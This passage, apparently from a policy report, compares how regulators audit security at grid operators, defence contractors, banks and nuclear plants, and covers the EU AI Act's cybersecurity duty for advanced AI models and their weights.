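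An operator that is audited every three years and keeps its logs for only 90 days will have about 8 per cent of the logs produced since its last audit. As evidence of retention, NERC suggests documents describing the process and reports showing that the system keeps logs for at least 90 days. Operators have to keep evidence of compliance for longer, generally three years. A review every 15 days produces at least 73 records over that time for each high-impact system. An auditor can use these records to check whether reviews took place, but usually cannot check whether the reviewer missed something in an old log.

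The minimum list of events to log includes logins but not which files a user opens or copies afterwards. A grid operator mainly fears that an intruder will take control of equipment, so a record of who logged in is useful. To detect theft of model weights, a developer would also need to log file reads and copies.

According to myctrl.tools' *CIP-009-6 2.1*, operators can meet the requirement to test recovery plans every 15 months with a tabletop discussion. The discussion may reveal that two people each expect the other to make the same decision, but it cannot show that a backup will load. A separate test of a sample of backups can check this, provided the sample is representative. In 2021 FERC staff advised operators to include backup images stored off-site in the sample.

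CIP-011-3 covers the re-use and disposal of equipment holding information that could help someone attack a grid system. Operators choose how to protect the information, such as by overwriting, encryption or destruction, and keep records of what they did. They do not have to remove it if the equipment moves to another system that the same requirement covers. An auditor therefore has to follow equipment between locations as well as check the records of wiped drives. FERC staff also found weaknesses in this area. In 2020 they told operators to review their procedures for tracking the re-use and disposal of substation equipment, and in 2021 to track where they stored sensitive system information.

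### What FERC found in its own audits

FERC has led CIP audits every year since fiscal year 2016, with staff from NERC and the regional organisations taking part. It publishes lessons from the audits without naming the operators. In 2025 its staff concluded that most of the procedures they examined met the mandatory requirements, but that potential violations and security risks remained.

The most persistent problem is working out which systems need protection. Lessons about identifying or rating systems appear in eight of the ten annual reports from 2017 to 2026. In 2025 FERC staff found that some operators had left small generators out of their calculations. Staff had seen operators running more than 500 of these generators from one interconnected grid, with a combined capacity above 1,700 megavolt-amperes (a unit close to the megawatt). An operator that omits them may rate its control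 centre as low impact, in which case the requirements in the table above drop out of both its security programme and the auditor's checklist.

Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account by a grid security consultancy, describes similar cases in the 2026 report. One company generated power above the registration threshold for more than a year before registering with NERC. Regional auditors schedule audits of registered operators, so a company that hasn't registered can be left off the schedule. In other cases, several operators had each rated their own systems as low impact, although an affiliate or contractor controlled all their generation from one place and the combined generation met the medium-impact criteria.

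Outsourcing caused other failures. One operator hired a contractor to keep its firewall rules up to date, but the contractor did not do the work, so unnecessary connections stayed open. Another relied on a vendor to test its door-access system every 24 months, and the vendor missed the deadline. In both cases the operator remained legally responsible but lacked the checks to notice the lapse in time.

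Cloud services are harder to fit into the standards. In 2025 FERC staff found two operators that used cloud services for access control without a written agreement on who was responsible for which security tasks. Neither could show that it complied. Even with an agreement, an operator may be unable to confirm background checks on the cloud company's employees, and the company is unlikely to let the operator run an active vulnerability test. Some vendors had advertised their services as CIP compliant when they met only some of the standards.

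FERC staff found AI tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot increasingly in use inside networks that the standards cover. Operators generally controlled these tools but handled the tools' access in different ways. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* argues that a vendor can extend a tool's abilities after the operator has approved its access, without anyone requesting a change. That argument, which FERC did not make, gives auditors a reason to compare a tool's current permissions with those the operator approved.

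FERC says only that it audits "several" operators a year, and does not say how many had each problem. The reports are good evidence of how controls fail, but they cannot show how common the failures are or whether audits have reduced successful attacks.

### Paperwork and slow rules

Critics often say that the CIP standards' detailed rules reward good paperwork and fall behind attackers. FERC acknowledges that auditors rely on operators' documents to determine compliance. In 2026 it estimated that about 400 operators would each need 577 hours and roughly $49,000 to update their documents for ten revised standards. The estimate covers three years and excludes the cost of ordinary compliance. The sum is small for a large utility, but even operators that do not adopt the new technology the revisions permit would bear this cost.

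Industry groups told FERC that the paperwork for exceptions can delay security improvements. Some equipment, such as satellite clocks and door control panels, cannot meet every requirement, so under the current rules an operator needs approval for an exception and must protect the equipment in another way. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, objected that operators must seek approval again when they add equipment to an existing exception, even if the protective measures stay the same. FERC agreed that these approvals can cause delays.

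Detailed rules can also expose poor security. The missed test of the door-access system was a clear violation because the standard required a test every 24 months and the operator had to prove that it had happened. Under a general duty to maintain the system, the operator could have argued that a late test was good enough. The paperwork criticism is strongest where a document can replace a technical check. One CIP standard, for example, requires a "paper or active vulnerability assessment" every 15 months.

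There is stronger evidence that the rules are slow to change. In early 2023 FERC ordered NERC to develop requirements for monitoring activity inside operators' networks, which can reveal an intruder who has already passed the outer defences. According to MRO (2026), another regional organisation, FERC approved the resulting standard in June 2025. Ontario is due to begin enforcing it in October 2028. Rules for cloud services have taken longer. The 2025 FERC staff report acknowledges that the current standards do not provide for them, and NERC is still working on a revision. Operators need time to change equipment without disrupting the power supply, but attackers can change their methods in the meantime.

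The regulators mainly respond by writing standards that set security objectives and letting operators choose how to meet them. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* presented this as a way to allow newer technology. In March 2026 FERC approved 11 standards revised in this way. They allow for virtualisation, in which software lets one physical computer do the work of several, and let operators keep their existing network designs.

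FERC was less willing to relax oversight of exceptions. NERC had proposed letting operators decide for themselves when a system could not meet a requirement, document the reason and choose an alternative protection. Several industry groups thought audits and spot checks would be enough to catch misuse. FERC disagreed because audits might not show soon enough how many exceptions operators were using or what they had done instead. It dropped the requirement for prior approval but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, require operators to report their exceptions, and send FERC an annual summary.

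The new approach should reduce delays, but auditors will have to judge more often whether an alternative protection is good enough. The mandatory reports will help them see where operators have departed from the usual requirements. NERC's first summary is due 12 months after the revised standards become mandatory, so FERC will not have a full year's figures on the exceptions until mid-2029.

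## US defence contractors: from self-reported scores to outside assessment

For years, US defence contractors could simply declare that they met the security rules in their contracts, while power grid operators had to show auditors evidence. In 2020 the Department of Defense (which the current administration also calls the Department of War) began replacing these declarations with outside assessments. It suspended the change in July 2026, four months before the main requirement was due to start.

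The rules protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is not classified but is restricted by law or government policy. Engineering drawings for a weapon part are a typical example. The department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Foreign states target these companies for this kind of information. The main fear for contractors, as for AI developers, is that a well-resourced spy will copy files, so in this respect they are a closer comparison than hospitals or grid operators.

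### Declared compliance and the 110-point score

Since 2016 the Department of Defense has required contractors that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) to apply NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Contractors accepted the requirements by signing a contract that included them, but until late 2020 they did not have to report how many they met.

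The department relied on companies' self-reported scores partly because there were so many companies. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit that accredits outside assessors for the department, argues that the government could not build an inspection force large enough to check them all. The Cyber AB has an interest in that conclusion, but the government's own assessment centre has never had the staff for tens of thousands of visits.

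For contracts awarded after 30 November 2020, contractors needed a score in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203. DIBCAC (2020), the government's assessment centre, told contractors that partial work earns little credit. Multifactor authentication is one exception, since a contractor that uses it only for remote and privileged users loses three points instead of five. A contractor cannot calculate a valid score without a system security plan, which describes its systems and how it protects them.

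The scoring method has no pass mark. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a contractor that scores below the maximum of 110 also reports the date by which it expects to reach it. A contractor could therefore honestly report a poor score and still compete for work, which reduced both the temptation to lie and the pressure to improve.

The method allows three kinds of assessment. Most scores come from Basic assessments, in which the contractor scores itself. Government assessors carry out the other two kinds. In a Medium assessment, they review documents and discuss them with the contractor. In a High assessment, they also watch employees to confirm that the controls work.

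### What inspectors found

The department's Inspector General had already checked whether contractors kept their security promises before scores existed. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started with 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Auditors dropped 17, mostly because the contract had expired or the contractor held no CUI on its own systems. They found deficiencies at the nine they assessed, including weak passwords, unrepaired vulnerabilities and failures to create and review reports of system activity. The auditors did not choose the 26 by statistical sampling, so the findings cannot be used to estimate how common such failures were across the industry.

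The auditors also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance and did not always know which contractors held CUI. Inspectors would therefore have had no reliable list of contractors to inspect.

A second audit covered ten universities and research contractors. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022), four did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, five did not use automated controls to restrict removable media such as USB drives, and two did not encrypt their workstations' hard drives. Officials responsible for one contractor replied that it relied on physical security instead. The auditors rejected this because physical security does little to stop an insider.

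Both audits tested controls, but neither compared declared scores with assessed ones. No government audit appears to have published that comparison for a sample of contractors, so the size of the typical gap is unknown. The gap was large in one enforcement case, though prosecutors do not choose typical companies. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score* describes a contractor that had a positive score on file when its assessed score was −142. The contractor, MORSECORP, had reported a score of 104 in January 2021, which was 246 points higher than the assessed score.

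Surveys suggest many contractors openly report low scores. In a vendor-commissioned survey of 302 contractors reported by MeriTalk (2026), the average score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Only 65 per cent of those that had submitted a score were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, down from 94 per cent in 2024. In another vendor's survey, also reported by MeriTalk, 96 per cent were confident that their score would survive a review, although only 60 per cent had a current one on file. The surveys used different wording for the confidence question, and neither included a check of the scores.

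When the Cyber AB applied the standard to its own systems, its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It explained that security staff who report problems to their managers may appear to be reporting their own failures, which can lead careful organisations to overrate themselves.

### The three levels of CMMC

The replacement is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the department created in 2020 and simplified in a rule finalised in October 2024. It adds few security requirements for most contractors and mainly changes who checks the existing ones. A company must hold the level the contract requires when it wins the contract.

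| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company itself | Every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company itself, or an accredited private firm if the CUI is defence-related | Every three years |
| 3 | CUI tied to critical programmes or high-value assets | The same 110, plus 24 against advanced attackers | DIBCAC | Every three years |

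Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. According to the office of the department's chief information officer (DoD CIO), a Level 2 self-assessment lapses if the company misses this affirmation.

CMMC allows few unmet requirements. At Level 1 the company must meet every requirement. At Level 2 it can receive a conditional status with at least 88 of the 110 points, provided that almost all the missing requirements are worth only one point each. It then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements and have the fixes checked, or the status expires. The health data regulator struggled to make organisations fix problems, but the defence department can refuse to award a contract, which puts pressure on a company only if it wants government work.

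For an outside assessment, the contractor chooses and pays a private firm. The firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment itself, which only DIBCAC is authorised to carry out, according to its parent agency, DCMA. A 2025 Inspector General audit found that the department had not effectively applied its procedures for vetting these firms, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting heightening compliance risks*.

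A company that makes a significant change to its network within the three years needs another full assessment, and The Cyber AB warns that this discourages security improvements. It recommends assessing only what has changed and giving credit for continuous monitoring.

### Logs, media and contingency plans

CMMC still uses Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, although NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024. The main requirements in Revision 2 on logs, media and recovery carry very different weights:

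| Control | What the contractor must do | Points lost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Keep logs detailed enough to investigate unauthorised activity | 5 |
| Log analysis | Connect findings from different logs to investigate suspicious activity | 5 |
| User identity | Trace actions to individual users | 3 |
| Logging failure | Raise an alert when logging fails | 1 |
| Log protection | Prevent unauthorised access to logs, and their alteration or deletion | 1 |
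| Sanitising media | Sanitise or destroy media that hold CUI before disposal or re-use | 5 |
| Backups | Protect the confidentiality of backups in storage | 1 |
| Incident response | Be able to detect, contain and recover from incidents | 5 |
| Incident test | Test the response | 1 |

Contractors decide which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how often to review them. The Cyber AB lists weekly log reviews as a continuing task, but neither the standard nor the health data rule sets an interval.

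The points are a poor guide to the risk of theft. A contractor could leave its logs open to tampering, its backups unprotected and its incident response untested, and still score 107 out of 110. An intruder could copy a backup and erase the log entries by exploiting two of those gaps, which together lower the score by only two points.

Sanitising media carries more weight, but a contractor also has to remove copies that end up in the wrong place. The 2019 audit describes classified information on a contractor's unclassified systems, including a commercial cloud and a webmail server. Neither the contractor nor the responsible defence agency dealt with it promptly, and the information stayed there unprotected for almost two years.

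Revision 2 has no section on contingency planning. NIST wrote the standard to protect confidentiality and left out measures that mainly keep information available, so a contractor could lose its only copy of a drawing without necessarily breaking any of the 110 requirements. The Cyber AB refers to "business continuity testing requirements" in the standard, but the closest requirement is to test incident response. For model weights, the standard covers the part of a contingency plan that deals with containment, and it covers keeping backups secret, but an auditor would need another standard to check whether a developer could restore its systems.

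### The shortage of assessors

In August 2026 The Cyber AB counted more than 110 assessment firms and more than 1,100 certified assessors, up from 92 and 633 in December 2025. It also counted about 2,000 contractors with Level 2 certificates from outside assessors. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) put the number of contractors needing Level 2 at about 80,000, while an industry executive quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put it at 100,000. About 2 to 2.5 per cent of the contractors needing a certificate therefore had one.

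Waiting times for assessments varied widely. In March 2026 an assessor quoted by Secureframe said that some assessment firms could start the following week, while others were booked eight months ahead. In June The Cyber AB's chief executive said that some had no openings until the end of the year, according to PreVeil (2026), which sells compliance software. There appears to be no official average.

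Candidate assessors need a background investigation that takes several months, even though most will see little or no CUI during an assessment. Each assessment requires at least three certified assessors. To lead one, an assessor needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit, and only 290 people had qualified by December 2025. New assessment firms also have to wait for DIBCAC, which had 14 in its queue at that point. The programme was then five years old, so states that will require auditors for AI developers by 2028 may also struggle to find enough in time.

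However, many contractors were not ready to be assessed. ISI, which advises contractors, estimated in *CMMC Bottleneck* that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 but had capacity for 1,496. It added that assessors were spending time on advice and practice assessments because so few clients were ready for the real one. Summit 7, which also sells compliance services, concluded in mid-2026 that capacity was growing faster than demand (*We Predicted 2026. Here's What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC*).

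Both explanations can be right at different stages. In early 2026 the immediate limit was the number of prepared contractors. But certifying 80,000 companies every three years would take about 2,200 assessments a month, and ISI estimated capacity at only two thirds of that. The number of assessors has grown since, which may have narrowed the gap. GAO found that the department had not documented a plan for a shortage of assessors and expected to manage one by waiving assessments, which could undermine the programme's purpose if done often.

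### The suspension of July 2026

The department had planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and mainly required self-assessments. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have brought in outside assessments for Level 2. The Cloud Security Alliance lists two more phases, in November 2027 and November 2028, which would have extended the requirements to Level 3 and then to most defence contracts.

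On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the programme. Under a 3 September memo, contracting officers had to remove requirements for outside assessments, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. Self-assessments and some government-led assessments continue, and contractors must still meet the underlying standard.

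Cost was a major reason. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification could cost a small company as much as $593,800. The head of SmartCert, which has five employees, told a House subcommittee in November that it had received a quote of just under $200,000. The department had estimated between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type of assessment.

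The department's estimate covers the assessment, while SmartCert's quote also included preparation and repairs. A contractor that handles CUI already has to pay for much of that additional work, even without an assessment. The suspension therefore saves an honest contractor the assessment fee, but it saves more for a contractor that never intended to do the work.

The task force may narrow the programme. SmartCert's head said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. In its request for comments, the department also asked how to make better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). The request drew more than 1,100 responses, DefenseScoop reported. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term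 changes by late October, but the department does not appear to have set a new date for Phase 2.

Large contractors can still demand certificates from their suppliers. In a survey by the assessment firm Redspin, only 10.6 per cent of subcontractors said that the companies they supply had paused CMMC requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). About 78 per cent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it. Redspin sells these assessments, and its respondents may be more committed to certification than the average contractor.

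### False declarations and the courts

With outside assessments suspended, the main deterrent to a false score is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. Deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth count as knowledge, so a contractor cannot escape liability by choosing not to check its score. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

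MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025. In November 2026 the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that consultants had told ILC in 2018, and again in 2024, that it lacked dozens of required controls. With those gaps, ILC would have scored −59 and 21 if it had kept the security plans needed to calculate the scores. ILC Astrospace allegedly had no current assessment on file, and ILC Dover's assessment allegedly did not meet the rules. The companies did not admit liability.

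The government did not allege a breach, so the law can punish poor security before anything is stolen. But the allegations covered almost seven years of contracts, and the case began with a lawsuit by ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment failed even with the threat of punishment. Large rewards encourage insiders to come forward, but an insider must still know that a declaration is false and be willing to sue their employer.

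## Banks and nuclear plants: attack exercises required by regulators

Auditors of hospitals, grid operators and defence contractors mostly check security controls one at a time. A real attacker tests many of them together, often when staff do not expect it. Some regulators of large banks and nuclear plants therefore require authorised attacks as well as ordinary inspections.

GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes a US plant whose cameras, alarms, vehicle barriers and bullet-resistant guard posts looked impressive. A checklist audit could have confirmed that this equipment was in place, but in each of three mock attacks, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area. They reached their targets in two of the three, although it was unclear whether guards had already stopped them. The owner said it spent $37 million on improvements over the next six months, and the plant's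 defense was adequate in a repeat inspection.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which runs these exercises, wrote in 2026 that they still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans and other documents. It wrote this in support of a proposal to reduce inspections, so it was not just defending its programme.

### A threat-led test of an EU bank

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules on how financial firms manage the risks of their computer systems. Selected firms must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow. This is an authorised attack exercise on live systems, modelled on the attackers the firm faces. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

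The duty applies mainly to banks large enough to disrupt the financial system if they failed, and to clearing houses and other institutions that markets depend on. Authorities can add or exempt firms. The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees the tests at the large banks it supervises directly. In its guide for those banks, the ECB (2025) says it may change how often they have to test.

For these tests the ECB uses TIBER-EU, a framework it first published with the EU's national central banks in 2018. The current version, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), explains how to carry out a test. Only DORA and the Commission's regulation are legally binding, and they take precedence if the framework differs.

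A bank first appoints a control team, a small group of its own staff who manage the test's risks and deal with the authority. The bank's ordinary security staff, who will have to detect the attack, do not know about the test. The control team proposes which critical services and systems to include, and the authority approves the scope.

A threat intelligence company then studies who is likely to attack this bank and what they would want. It describes these attackers in a report and proposes scenarios based on them. The control team selects at least three scenarios, again with the authority's approval.

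The testers carry out the scenarios on the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. A copy would not reproduce the forgotten accounts, temporary settings and staff habits of the real systems, although it would be safer to test. Banks under direct ECB supervision must hire outside testers, while other firms may sometimes use their own staff. If one of the bank's defences stops the testers, the control team can help them past it so that they can test the defences behind it.

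After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers write a report on what they did, and the defenders write one on what they noticed. Both groups then go through the attack together. They also try variations and discuss what the defenders could have done differently. This practice, called purple teaming, became mandatory in the 2025 version of the framework, according to Law360's *ECB's TIBER-EU 2.0* (2025).

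The joint review is a particularly good check on logging. An auditor who samples a log cannot see events it failed to record. But the testers know what they did and when, so the bank can look for each action in its logs. It can tell whether the system missed the action, recorded it without raising an alert, or raised an alert that nobody followed up.

The bank must also send the authority a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of leaving the weakness unrepaired. The authority then attests that the bank carried out the test according to the rules, which allows authorities in other EU countries to accept the test. A bank can receive this attestation even if its defenders failed to stop the attack.

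DORA has applied for less than two years, so some firms may not yet have had their first test under it. The UK's programme is older and has published more about what such tests find.

### CBEST and its latest findings

The Bank of England launched its testing programme, CBEST, in 2014. A CBEST test has much the same stages as a TIBER-EU test, from threat intelligence to a repair plan. The main legal difference is that UK supervisors ask particular firms to take part, whereas DORA sets a three-year interval in law.

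The Bank and the UK's two main financial regulators regularly publish the weaknesses found in these tests, without naming the firms. The latest report, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, draws on tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and companies that run market infrastructure. It came out in January 2026 and set no new regulatory expectations, according to A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026).

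Many of the weaknesses were basic. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* describes systems that firms had not securely configured or updated, even though the firms had access to information about known vulnerabilities. The regulators also told firms to manage passwords and other credentials better, use multifactor authentication, separate parts of their networks and detect intruders earlier, according to FIN.'s *BoE publishes 2025 CBEST thematic*. They called some of the gaps "foundational" and warned that quick fixes would not be enough, Rowe reports in *Bank of England on cyber defences*.

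An ordinary audit could have looked for most of these problems. Large financial firms have had rules on passwords and software updates for years, so the tests probably found places where staff had not applied the rules, or systems that the rules did not cover. Testers need to find only one such gap and have weeks to look, while an auditor who checks a sample may miss it.

Firms that have not been tested recently can also learn from the results. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), one of the two UK regulators, reports that it has shared the CBEST themes with the industry and encouraged firms to work on solutions together.

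### The attacker that a US nuclear plant must withstand

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run mock attacks on nuclear power plants, called force-on-force inspections, since 1991. It bases them on a "design basis threat", a written description of the attackers that a plant must be able to defeat, including their number, training, weapons and tactics. The NRC publishes a general version but keeps the details secret. All power plants must defend against the same threat, which concerns sabotage. Two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium must also be able to prevent its theft, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*.

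The description sets out the attacks the NRC thinks plants must be ready for, given what a private guard force can reasonably do, rather than the worst attack that could happen. Plants do not have to defend against an "enemy of the United States", such as a foreign government. A similar exclusion for AI developers would leave out the attackers at RAND's top two security levels.

A written definition of the attacker gives plants a threat to prepare for and inspectors a fixed standard. It also gives the industry a reason to lobby for a weaker attacker, because each added weapon or person can cost plants money. The NRC strengthened the definition in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and GAO later examined how it had done so.

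The NRC's threat analysts first proposed changes based on intelligence about terrorist groups. The nuclear industry objected that some of the weapons in the proposal would be too expensive to defend against, or that only an enemy state would use them. The analysts then dropped certain weapons. The agency's commissioners left out two more that the analysts had considered plausible, on the grounds that a private guard force could not reasonably be expected to defend against them.

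NRC officials told GAO that the analysts had changed their proposal after further study of the intelligence, not because of the industry's objections. GAO considered the process generally logical but thought it created the appearance that the industry had influenced the threat assessment. It recommended that a different office consult the industry, so that the analysts could work independently, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably handle. The commissioners could still consider cost under these recommendations, but it would be easier to see when they had chosen a weaker attacker than the intelligence suggested.

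Financial regulators have threat intelligence specialists describe the likely attackers for each test, rather than using a single definition for all banks. The specialists can consider recent attacks and what makes a particular bank attractive to attackers. But two banks may face quite different tests, so their results are hard to compare. A bank also has some influence over its own test, because its control team helps choose the scenarios.

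### Exercises and results in 2025

US law requires a force-on-force exercise at each nuclear plant at least every three years. Before the September 11 attacks, the NRC held one at each plant about once every eight years.

In the 2025 inspections, NRC staff spent a week at each plant studying its defences and holding tabletop drills. They then wrote attack scenarios with advice from serving members of US special operations forces. After a two-week gap, a specially trained team carried out the mock attacks with simulated weapons. One group of guards took part in the exercise while another continued to protect the plant. If the exercise exposed a significant weakness, the plant had to add temporary protection where needed until it could make a lasting repair.

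The NRC completed 33 exercises that year, in 17 inspections at power plants and one at a fuel facility. It rated 30 of them effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards prevent the loss of a full set of critical equipment, but the attackers reach part of it. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC rated eight exercises ineffective, with no more than two in any year. It classed the resulting findings as having very low security significance.

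These results suggest that most plants can defeat the kind of attacker the NRC defines under exercise conditions. They are weaker evidence of how plants would perform in a surprise attack, because the guards know an exercise is coming.

### Advance notice and artificial conditions

GAO observed three inspections for its 2006 report. The NRC told plants the date 8 to 12 weeks ahead and used the same schedule of daytime and night-time attacks in each exercise. The mock attackers usually started soon after the agreed period began, so guards could roughly predict when they would attack.

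Some guards may have known more about an exercise than when it would take place. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that could have revealed the targets. In another inspection, guards could see the attackers getting into position. GAO also found that exercises ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, which could leave the plant's inner defences untested. In bank tests, testers can still reach the inner defences when the control team helps them past an outer one.

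Artificial conditions can also make a plant's security look worse than it is, for example if the equipment that simulates weapons fails. At one site, problems with this equipment and poorly trained referees helped prevent the NRC from reaching a clear result, and it had to hold a second inspection.

The NRC defends advance notice on grounds of safety and logistics. Its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* says that plants need time to organise the two sets of guards. In 2003, NRC officials argued that someone could be shot in an exercise held without notice, CBS News reported. After an earlier GAO report that year, the NRC (2003) accused GAO of drawing broad conclusions from "relatively minor, isolated problems". By 2006 the NRC had changed its safety checks to protect information about the scenarios, and had told inspectors to watch for signs that guards knew what was coming.

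Safety is a good reason to tell armed guards that an exercise will take place, but it does not justify a predictable starting time or careless handling of the targets. The NRC could change both without surprising the guards. Nobody risks being shot in a bank test, so the defenders do not need to know about it.

### The move to plant-run exercises

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved major changes to the programme, most of which their staff had set out in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The NRC will stop using the terms "effective" and "ineffective" because the staff thought they encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. A failed exercise will no longer count as a violation in itself, but plants must still correct the weaknesses it exposes. Plants may also write the detailed scenarios, using targets and attacker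 characteristics that the NRC selects, and the NRC will review them.

The NRC's commissioners went further than their staff had proposed. Under the agency's *Staff Requirements* (2026), it will stop running its own attack exercises after the current cycle ends in 2028 and will instead observe one that the plant runs. The nuclear industry's trade association had asked the agency in July 2025 to end the NRC-led exercises.

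Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, compared the planned exercises to professional wrestling. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argued that the exercises would create unacceptable conflicts of interest and violate the NRC's mandate from Congress.

Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, replied to such concerns in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), saying that the NRC would still choose the target and that plants' knowledge of their own facilities would make the scenarios more realistic. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the changes to security inspections as a whole preserve the inspections' basic goals while using about half the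 resources.

Groom's argument is a reason to consult a plant's staff about scenarios, but not to let the plant run the exercise. The law requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest, and the agency has relied on an independent team of attackers, standard equipment that it supplies, and scenarios that it writes. According to the NRC, none of these safeguards applies when it observes a plant's own exercise. Its staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for the transition, so the agency still has time to replace the safeguards.

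### Secret findings and public results

The NRC, like NERC, keeps the details of security failures secret, but Congress requires it to report its exercise results each year in classified and unclassified versions. The public version gives the number of exercises and their outcomes, and a restricted annex describes the weaknesses. The NRC also publishes whether each power plant has had a security finding above the lowest level of seriousness, but not what the inspectors found.

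Outsiders can see from the NRC's figures whether failures are becoming more common, but not what caused them. The CBEST reports describe common causes without revealing which firms had them. A regulator could publish both counts and common causes if it oversaw enough firms that readers couldn't work out which one had a particular weakness. That would be difficult in an industry with only a handful of companies.

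The NRC's public figures will become less useful once it drops its ratings. Its staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because the exercises would no longer have formal outcomes. Bank tests show that an exercise can lead to repairs without a pass or fail grade, but the supervisor needs to see the findings and follow up on the repair plan. Without grades, outsiders would need other figures, such as the number of serious weaknesses found and the share repaired on time.

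### What a passed test does not prove

A plant that defeats the NRC's mock attackers has not shown that it could defeat stronger ones. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to defend itself is essentially limited to attacks similar to the defined threat. The NRC accepts a similar limit in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, where it says it expects good security programmes and regular exercises to prepare a plant for an attack equivalent to that threat.

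Even against that threat, one or two exercises are a small sample. A plant that would lose to 30 per cent of the attacks that fit the definition has a 70 per cent chance of winning one exercise and, if the outcomes are independent, a 49 per cent chance of winning two. The NRC's staff wanted two NRC-run exercises in each inspection, partly because a single one may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners kept one NRC-run exercise, along with an inspection of an exercise run by the plant.

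A test also provides little evidence about systems outside its scope. Force-on-force exercises test a plant's physical defences, while separate inspections cover cybersecurity. In 2025 those inspections produced 41 of the 61 security findings at nuclear power plants. The NRC will now inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, because its staff believe that compliance has improved. The staff acknowledged that the longer interval could delay the discovery of weaknesses that plants miss.

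A successful defence also does not rule out an earlier break-in. A bank's security team might catch every tester without knowing that an intruder had copied customer data months before. An auditor would still need the bank's logs to look for that intruder.

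## The EU AI Act: security duties and the AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to secure them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce that duty through its AI Office. Officials can demand documents and examine a model without waiting for a theft. It is less certain whether they can inspect a developer's logs and buildings, and the Act gives them no express power to order the kind of attack exercise that bank supervisors use.

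### The duty and the models it covers

Article 55, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires a provider to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 115*, a passage from the Act's preamble, names accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the threats, and suggests securing weights and servers with cyber and physical access controls. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

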